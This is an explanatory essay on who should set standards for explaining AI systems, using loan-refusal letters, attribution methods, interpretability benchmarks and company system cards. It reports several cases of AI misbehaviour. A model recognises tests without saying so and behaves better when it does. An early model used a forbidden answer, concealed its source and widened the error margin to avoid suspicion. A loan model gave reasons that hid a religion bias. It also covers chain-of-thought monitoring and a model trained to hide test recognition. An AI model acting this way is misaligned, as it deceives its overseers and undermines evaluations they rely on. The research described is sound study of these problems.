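# Who Should Set the Standards for Explaining AI Systems

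## What is a standard for explaining AI, and who could set it?

Banks, employers and the public rely on AI systems whose results they cannot trace step by step, and often the people who built the systems can't either. Engineers choose a system's design and training data, but a training process sets the numbers that determine what it does. Interpretability is the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs, and also the degree to which people can understand how it does so. An explanation standard is a rule or shared norm that specifies who must explain what about a system to whom, how to test whether the explanation is true, and who checks it. These standards can be laws, research habits or company policies.

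AI Singapore's *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (2024), the record of a meeting between regulators, companies and academics, gives the everyday example of a refused loan. Alice applies to a bank that scores applications with an AI model. She supplies all the information the bank wants but is refused without a reason, so she does not know what to change before she tries again. If the model picked up a bias from its training data, the bias remains and affects the next applicants too.

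A very different case comes from the safety testing of general-purpose models, which answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one test the model played a shopping assistant on an invented darknet market, and a simulated user told it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test. But a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into text produced the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

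Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic found it in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, mostly unspoken, and could not classify another 9.4%. Counted by conversation branch, about 29% showed some unspoken awareness. In coding sessions inside the company, the tool flagged seven of about 2,700 turns. When researchers weakened the internal signals for test awareness in an earlier version of the model, it misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with misuse. The model's good behaviour in the tests was therefore partly due to recognising them. Anthropic again reported significant rates of evaluation awareness for a later model, Mythos 5, some of it unspoken.

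People who ask for an explanation of an AI system want different things. Alice wants a reason she can act on or dispute. The engineer who maintains the scoring model wants to know whether it relies on an accidental pattern in the data, and can use far more technical detail than Alice. A regulator wants to know whether the bank discriminates, which no single letter will show. In the uranium test, an engineer wants to find the internal state behind the refusal, while a government deciding how far to trust the model wants to know whether the test result means anything.

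Official definitions divide along similar lines. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. US agencies use an engineer's definition: how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks for easy-to-understand information that lets affected people see how an outcome came about.

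In practice, explanations of AI have mostly served engineers. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods, most of them for internal engineering work and few to benefit users. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. Transparency is broader than explanation (it includes things like labels on AI-generated content), and the policy group was small and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. Still, all three groups had much the same idea of what transparency is for, so differences over the word's meaning do not explain the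 gap.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow. A short decision tree is a list of yes-or-no questions. A regression model is a weighted sum, so anyone with the weights and Alice's application can redo the calculation by hand. Participants in AI Singapore's roundtable took the common view that such models are often less accurate than opaque ones.

When people cannot understand a model by itself, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation, one made after the fact. The most common type, feature attribution, divides a result among the inputs. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, gives the example of an applicant who was refused credit. The applicant's score for "good credit" was 0.32, compared with an average of 0.7, and the attribution lists how much each feature of the applicant's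 file raised or lowered the score relative to that average.

When factors interact, the way a score is divided among them can affect which reasons a refused applicant is given. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method, a standard way of computing attributions, starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. Whichever of the interacting pair is switched second gets the whole 4, and each is second in half of the orders, so each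 is assigned 2. A letter with room for two reasons will therefore name missed payments and credit checks, and omit the two factors that together added 4. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using this method to choose the reasons in refusal letters.

A counterfactual states what change to the inputs would alter the result. On the same figures, it points Alice to different factors from those in the letter. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use alone would remove the full 4, more than she would gain from correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit-use entry were a clerical error, the letter would give her no reason to check it. The arithmetic is correct, but attribution divides responsibility for a score among the inputs, and Alice may care more about what she can fix.

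Mechanistic interpretability examines a neural network's internal computations through its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The tool in the uranium case is an example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports training one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the words alone. If the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, the description must have carried information about them. The method has already been useful to engineers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated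 the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

The same researchers, who work at Anthropic, concede that the descriptions get details wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. They also cannot directly observe whether the model "believes" it is being tested. They can only check whether the tool reports test awareness more often where one would expect it. It does so more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often after they rewrite a test to look realistic.

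The last kind, a chain of thought, is the easiest to read. It is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This text is an output like any other and may omit things that affected the answer, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached its decision.

### How a plausible explanation can be false

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had language models act as loan officers and gave them pairs of applications that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the difference was a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, rejected one application and approved the other. Its reasoning in both cases discussed the debt-to-income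 ratio, which was identical. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

One flipped pair could be chance, so the researchers ran 2,500 applications and compared the number of flips in each direction. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is modest, and models have changed since then. But the example is awkward for any explanation standard because each explanation would seem acceptable to someone reading it. The ratio was in the file, lenders have good reason to consider it, and an applicant given "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason would have nothing to object to. Someone would have to run many matched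 applications through the model to discover that the explanation was false.

A model's silence about being tested is just as hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) describes a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor. Yet it mentioned tests unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less likely to recognize tests.

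### Three decisions

An explanation standard combines three decisions, and they need not all fall to the same people.

Somebody has to decide what explanation is owed, and to whom. This is largely settled in American consumer credit. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

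Someone also has to decide which test shows that an explanation is faithful. The CFPB doesn't require a particular method for picking the reasons for a denial, but it gives two examples. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons for the same denial. Researchers have many more formal tests, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Whoever picks the test therefore has some influence over which explanations pass.

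The remaining decision is who checks. Alice cannot, because she has only the letter and the bank has the model. Anthropic made all three decisions itself when it measured unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. It chose to publish the measurements, defined unspoken awareness as whatever its methods for inspecting the model's internals suggest, and had its own researchers apply those methods. It was candid that one of its two detectors was somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the other, but readers of the system card cannot check the measurements themselves.

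### Who could make them

Developers are the obvious candidates, because they have access to the system and can change it. The organisation that uses a model may not have developed it (a bank can buy its scoring model), and then the two have to settle which of them owes Alice an answer. The wider research community invents the explanation methods and most of the tests for them, and its publishing habits become norms without anyone passing a rule.

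Standards bodies write the detailed specifications that companies and laws can refer to. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, for instance, that the international association of insurance supervisors has advised that auditors and supervisors will need more technical information than policyholders. Regulators can compel a company to give an explanation. When someone sues, courts decide whether the law required an explanation and whether the one given was good enough. Brookings notes that in the American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the opacity of a criminal risk score did not violate due process.

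An outside examiner is any person or body that studies or checks a developer's AI systems without being employed by the developer. Auditors are outside examiners who check a company against a stated standard. Diakopoulos (2026) observes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the expectations behind an audit can come from ethical principles, standards bodies or regulations, so someone other than the auditor often decides what to check for. Companies also audit themselves. Diakopoulos thinks the value of these internal audits depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has, and he prefers to call a product team's review of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance". Unlike auditors, independent scientists choose their own questions. Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have.

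These groups overlap a good deal, and academics are the clearest example. Donnelly and colleagues, who work at research institutes in Tübingen, are in the same field as Anthropic's interpretability researchers, cite the same papers and use some of the same tools, but have no position in the company. They wanted to know whether existing methods can detect unspoken test awareness, and to check this they needed a model for which the right answer was known. They took Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried ten simple detectors known as linear probes, one of them from Anthropic, and two newer families of methods. None identified the marked answers reliably. They did not try the text-producing tool from the uranium case, so the result does not refute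 Anthropic's measurements, but it is a reason to repeat them.

This kind of work depends on what companies release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could read signs of test awareness from the activations of six models because all six had open weights. Outsiders cannot do the same with Claude unless Anthropic gives them access. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found the religion effect just by sending in applications and reading the replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who are company employees, released their training code and versions of their tool for open models, so outsiders can test the method even if they cannot test it on Claude. "Internal" and "external" can refer to a person's employer, field or access to the model, so someone may be internal in one respect and external in another.

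People disagree about who should make the three decisions. Those who favour developers argue that competition and reputation will push companies to explain their systems, and that companies know those systems and their users better than any official does. Those who favour outside bodies reply that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own explanations, and that people in Alice's position have little influence over what it explains.

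## Do researchers agree on what makes an explanation good?

A serious argument for leaving explanation standards to the research community is that explanation methods are young and change quickly, and few people outside the field can judge them. A rule that names a method today may oblige companies to keep using it after researchers have found that it does not work, so on this view rules should wait for the science. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give this view some support in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call the field early-stage compared with other sciences, and they note that people outside it often lack the knowledge of model internals that its methods require.

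The argument depends on researchers being able to tell a good explanation from a bad one, but in 2017 they had no agreed way to do so. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation still relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. The most demanding tests explanations with people doing the actual job. To find out whether an explanation helps doctors diagnose, researchers give it to doctors who are making diagnoses and compare it with the help that a human's explanation provides. A less demanding level uses lay people and a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input. The least demanding level uses no people and relies on a formula, such as the number of factors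 an explanation mentions, as a proxy for quality.

At the top level, researchers would test whether applicants who receive refusal letters like Alice's find more errors in their files or do better the next time they apply. At the middle level, they would test whether volunteers who read her letter can predict which changes would have got her the loan. At the bottom level, they might just count the reasons it gives. That count is a good measure only if someone has shown that short letters help people, so Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate such formulas against human studies. They imagined a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, with an experiment for every cell, and conceded that filling it would be expensive.

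DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for some of the human studies. Its explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded about a dozen teams to build systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree. DARPA required the teams to test their explanations on people, which the field's own publishing habits did not. A separate group worked on the psychology of explanation. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse.

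Such tests have not become the norm. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, cites a review in which 58% of studies on explainable AI included any quantitative evaluation. The paper also finds that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation and that most do not specify how to evaluate one.

### Does the explanation change when the model does?

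A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's classification. Researchers often judged these maps by eye until Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the model had learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output, and redrew the map after each step. A map that depends on what the model has learned should look very different once all the learned weights have been replaced.

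They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. A method that gives the same map for both models cannot be explaining anything about the relationship between images and their correct labels.

Two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the model the researchers scrambled. The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. They had seemed convincing because the outline of a bird is roughly where a person expects a bird classifier to look. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers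 had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels, from strongest evidence against the classification to strongest evidence for it, lost its correlation with the original almost immediately.

Suppose a health regulator in 2017 had required hospitals to attach a Guided BackProp map to every AI reading of a scan. Hospitals could have complied with pictures that hardly depended on the model, and the rule would have fixed a weak method in place. But the test that exposed the method is easy to understand, and a regulator could require companies to run it without naming any explanation method.

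The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image model. But passing it proves little, since a map can change when the model is scrambled and still be wrong about the intact model. Failing it may also prove less than it seemed to, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task and the data. Its experiments used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random model.

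### How often do methods disagree?

When two methods explain the same decision differently, at least one may be misleading. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

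The researchers used the interviews to develop six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of top reasons that two explanations have in common. If two methods each name four reasons for refusing Alice and share two of them, they score 0.5. A stricter measure counts a shared reason only if both methods rank it in the same position, so if only one of the two does, the score drops to 0.25.

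They then compared six methods on four datasets: the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, news sentences, and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their files have 20 features instead of seven. On news text, most pairs scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which work on whole patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that work on single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is almost no relationship.

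Finally, the researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements involving it. Most of the participants had used explanation methods in their work, so the results cast doubt on the claim that specialists can judge explanations, at least as of 2022.

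Researchers now understand better why the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the conflicts to the methods calculating different things. Every attribution compares the applicant with something, which may be an average person, a blank file or a sample of other applicants. The methods also differ in how they handle a factor treated as absent, so the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually badly posed. The survey proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies at least report their assumptions. The CFPB's two examples of how a lender may pick its reasons also use different points of comparison.

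Several methods can agree on an explanation and all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness. It applied three methods to the same German loan data and found similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's checking account. Two of the three are versions of the Shapley method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. *GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to find the regions of a dataset in which explanations agree.

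Explanations can also differ because the models do. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially when one is built from decision trees and the other is linear. Two banks could both refuse Alice and give different reasons, each true of its own model. An auditor who expected equally accurate models to have the same explanation would wrongly suspect one of the banks.

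### Benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability got its own common tests in 2025. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks and scores on which researchers can compare methods. Part of it tests whether a method can find where a language model stores a particular concept. Take the carried one in the sum 17 + 25:

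1. A researcher guesses that the model adds the way children learn to at school, and submits the place in its activations that supposedly holds the carried one.
2. The benchmark runs the model on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and records the numbers at that place.
3. It runs the model on 17 + 25, where the right answer is 42, but overwrites the numbers at that place with the recorded ones.
4. If the researcher is right, the model has now lost the carried one and should answer 32.
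5. The benchmark repeats this with many pairs of sums. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

This test is much stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because the model has to change its answer in the way the explanation predicts. No method did well at finding the carried 1 in addition. Results were at chance with Google's Gemma 2, and with Meta's Llama 3.1 the best method reached 65% in its best layer. The same method reached 100% in its best layer when looking for the answer to simple multiple-choice questions. A low score could mean that the method failed to find the carried 1 or that the model adds in some other way.

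Another part of MIB scores circuits, the small sets of components thought to perform a task. The benchmark replaces the activations of everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a different input, then measures how far the model still scores the right answer above a wrong one. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the full model, by 8 with only the circuit intact, and by 2 with every component replaced. The circuit then recovers (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75, of the full model's behaviour. The benchmark repeats this calculation for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and averages the gap between each result and 1, so a perfect score is 0. Random circuits scored about 0.7, while the best methods mostly scored below 0.1.

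Researchers can tell good explanations from bad ones by this definition, but they use more than one. MIB also has a score that rewards finding the components that help the model get the answer right, whereas the score above also counts components that hurt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open contest that used the benchmark. Four teams entered ten methods, and none clearly won for circuits because the best method depended on the score. The organisers also warned that a flexible enough search tool can learn a concept itself and then "find" it in a model that does not contain it. A method could therefore rise in the rankings without its explanations becoming more accurate.

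Sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools, rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. MIB found that these features were no better than the model's raw neurons for locating known concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, had just tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. They found that gains on the measures researchers usually optimised did not reliably make the tools more useful, and that simpler methods beat them on several tasks.

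About a year later, one of SAEBench's own authors tested whether its measures were reliable. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and checked whether a higher score meant a closer match to them. Two of the measures failed badly enough that he advises against using them. One of these trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing a few features also removes the bias. At some settings, both measures gave lower scores the longer a sparse autoencoder trained. When he compared similar sparse autoencoders, only seven of 34 scores could show differences between them beyond chance variation, and four of those seven measured only how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

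I would not read this as a scandal.

A researcher in the field found and published faults in two SAEBench measures within about 14 months. But a regulator that had written SAEBench into a rule in 2025 would have adopted both.

### Can researchers verify an explanation for a regulator?

These benchmarks were already available when Orgad and colleagues wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* in May 2026, but the paper still describes a field without agreed standards. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. They often compare interpretability methods only with each other, although on one benchmark plain prompting or further training often steered a language model better. The paper proposes judging interpretability by what it helps people decide and do, such as whether a developer can fix a fault or a doctor knows when to overrule the system.

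Regulators may want credible assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, perhaps without having full access to it. The paper calls this "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. Researchers can use MIB to confirm that a particular place in a small model holds the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not to establish that a large model has no hidden tendency to behave differently when nobody is testing it.

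The premise of the science-first argument is about half true, because researchers have become good at showing that certain explanations are bad but are much less good at certifying that one is right. This is a strong reason not to name particular methods in law, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since a rule can require a company to disclose its method and assumptions or to run a test that exposes known failures.

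Some purposes do not require a theory of explanation. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises Maya Krishnan's argument that interpretability is only a means to ends such as fairness, and that people should concentrate on those ends and use whatever tools achieve them. The loan experiment with matched applications fits her argument because it detected the effect of religion by comparing decisions, and would have done so even if the model had given no reasons.

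### Explanations for whom?

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, and two co-authors argued in 2017 that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and neglecting the people who would use them. Miller extended the argument in 2019. Orgad and colleagues summarise him as saying that much of the field ignores decades of findings about explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of those findings is that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Alice wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and a list of how she differs from the average applicant may not tell her.

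The research described above tends to support Miller. Krishna and colleagues took their definition of disagreement from data scientists, who look at the top five to ten factors, and interviewed nobody who had been refused a loan. MIB and SAEBench involve no users.

One reply is that users are poor judges of whether an explanation is true. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which lay people's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was to the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. If a hospital chose explanations by asking doctors which ones they trusted, it might choose those that confirmed the doctors' opinions. Specialists therefore have to test faithfulness separately.

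Another reply is that research can be worthwhile without a particular user in mind. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, argues for following curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Someone refused a loan doesn't need to know where Llama stores the carried one when it adds two numbers, but the techniques for finding it might later help an engineer find something that matters. Both replies are reasonable, but they mainly concern which test researchers should use. They don't give researchers a special claim to decide what explanation Alice is owed, which is the main target of Miller's criticism.

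### Should the black box be there at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the field is working on the wrong problem for many important decisions. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for US senators, she argues that post hoc explanations are often unfaithful and that people should not generally trust them. She proposes instead that nobody should use a black-box model for a high-stakes decision about someone's life if an equally accurate readable model can be built. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She allows exceptions where the model is always right or where people can easily check the result.

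The proposal depends on Rudin's claim that for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, models small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning when the outcome is uncertain. Her example from lending is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO and others asked entrants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it, because the organisers did not think an accurate readable model was possible. Newer algorithms have since produced index-card models that are as accurate as deep learning on the same data. With a model like that, Alice could add up her own score, and the bank would not need to choose between attribution methods.

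Not everyone accepts Rudin's claim about accuracy. Krishna and colleagues share the common view that complex models often do better, and they cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. Rudin's statement dates from around 2023, and researchers have since developed new kinds of large models for tabular data, so the comparison needs repeating. Her rule permits a black box wherever no readable model is as accurate. But applying the rule requires someone to search for a readable model, and a bank that prefers its black box has little reason to search hard.

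The rule is much less useful for large language models. Rudin lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models, along with speech recognition and computer vision. For images, though, she points to neural networks that show their reasoning by comparing parts of a picture with known examples. Her rule could still stop a bank from having a language model decide on loans if a model that fits on an index card would do as well. But it offers no substitute for the model in the uranium test, so a regulator there has to rely on the methods that researchers cannot yet verify.

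## How do AI companies set standards for themselves?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models usually make all three decisions about explanation themselves. Their staff choose the method, run the test, decide what result would worry them and write the report. This report, called a system card, is the nearest equivalent to the letter that Alice's bank has to send her. A regulator decided what that letter must contain, but companies largely decide for themselves what goes into a system card.

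OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, gives a simple example of a company setting its own threshold. OpenAI decided in advance that it would investigate further if the model's score on a biochemistry test was 30% higher than the previous model's. The score rose from 30.97% to 32.32%, an increase well below that threshold. The threshold may be sensible, but readers who would have chosen a lower one, such as 10%, have no say in it.

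Company staff can see things that outsiders usually can't. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's activations step by step. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, might have seen just a correct number with a believable margin of error.

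Developers can also fix what they find. Anthropic's researchers compared the model before and after the later stages of its training and found that cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions had become more common, while destructive actions and concealment had become somewhat rarer. In some cases they traced a change to particular training data just by searching for key phrases, which nobody without that data could have done.

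The same position gives a company reasons to be lenient with itself. If its newest model is hard to explain, the company has to weigh that against the customers it would lose by delaying the release. It also chooses which results to publish and can change a test after an unwelcome result. This matters even if the company is honest. Most of these choices have a respectable technical reason, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it was the only one.

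### How Anthropic measured unspoken test awareness

Anthropic used white-box methods, which inspect a model's internals, to measure unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The researchers first removed test conversations whose set-up mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then applied the text-producing tool from the uranium case at one point in each turn, just before the model's reply, because the model often stores information about the reply there. They graded the tool's text for signs of test awareness and separately graded the replies for open mentions of a test.

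*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, divides the 7.6% of turns that showed awareness into three groups. The awareness appeared only in the tool's text in 6.5% of turns, only in what the model wrote in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from an outside evaluator, compares the 6.5% with the 0.8%. This slightly understates how often the model's writing showed awareness, which was 1.1% of turns including the 0.3%.

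Anthropic's other detector, a probe, did not produce these figures. The researchers built it by comparing the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe the same situation without the announcement. The probe was noisy, and they used it mainly to find examples that both methods flagged.

The split also gives a rough check on the tool. The model openly mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the tool's text clearly showed awareness in only about a quarter of those, possibly because the tool reads a single point before the reply, while the model may recognise the test only during its reasoning. The 6.5% could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, since the tool's text sometimes includes made-up details. The tool flagged very few turns in the company's internal coding sessions, but Anthropic warns that false alarms may be more common in real situations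 with stakes as high as those in the audits.

The rate was particularly high in some of the tests that matter most for safety, such as tests of how the model behaves when someone is about to shut it down. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these tests and on others. When researchers weakened an earlier version's test awareness, it helped with misuse more often, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. That is fairly reassuring about those three behaviours, at least in the earlier version.

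In another test, a simulated credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to her accounts and hinted that she might be planning suicide. The model gently offered crisis-line numbers, and in its written reasoning it treated her as a person who might be in distress. But the tool's text described an assistant being graded against a rubric. A regulator would want to know whether a real customer would get the same care, and this test alone cannot show that.

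In May 2026 Anthropic published more figures in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, its announcement of the tool. The most prominent was 16%, from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while it writes code. Claude never mentioned the test in writing. The 16% comes from a different test than the 6.5%, so it does not update that figure.

| What Anthropic examined | Signs of unspoken test awareness |
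|---|---|
| Mixed audit conversations with Mythos Preview | 6.5% of turns |
| Coding sessions with Mythos Preview inside the company | about 0.3% of turns |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% of the time |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations whose users had agreed to share them for training | less than 1% |

The gap between tests and real use is good evidence that the tool detects something. Anthropic also tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who had the tool, but not the training data, identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the tool. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes in the tool's text and trying to confirm them with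 independent methods. One such method, the probe, gave only weak support for the Mythos Preview figures.

### How OpenAI scores a chain of thought

OpenAI has relied more on models' written reasoning. Its main measure is monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer something about a model's behaviour from the evidence it is given. The monitor is usually another language model, and the evidence may be the monitored model's chain of thought, its actions or both.

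OpenAI's researchers chose monitorability over faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but the omission doesn't hinder a monitor that can fill in the step. The researchers consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement for safety monitoring, and hard or impossible to measure. Their choice is reasonable for a company that wants to catch misbehaviour, but it would suit Alice less well, because she needs the actual reasons she was refused, whether or not a monitor could have guessed them.

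In one of OpenAI's tests, a model answers the same medical question many times, sometimes with the patient's own guess at the diagnosis in the prompt and sometimes without it. If the model gives that diagnosis more often when the prompt includes the guess, the guess must have influenced some of the answers. A monitor reads the model's chain of thought and judges whether the guess influenced the answer.

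OpenAI summarises the results as g-mean², the squared geometric mean of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so squaring it just gives the product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

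Suppose the patient's guess influenced 100 answers and had no effect on another 100. The monitor catches 90 of the first group and correctly clears 80 of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every answer would catch all the influenced ones but clear none of the others, so it would score 1 × 0 = 0. A simple average would give it 0.5, which is much too high because its flags don't distinguish influenced answers from the rest.

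In practice nobody can see which individual answers the guess influenced, so OpenAI has to estimate the share. If the model gives the patient's diagnosis in 18 of 30 runs with the guess and 12 of 30 without it, the rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the guess accounts for roughly 0.2/0.6, or a third, of the 18 answers. But a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, in which case there was no influence for the monitor to find.

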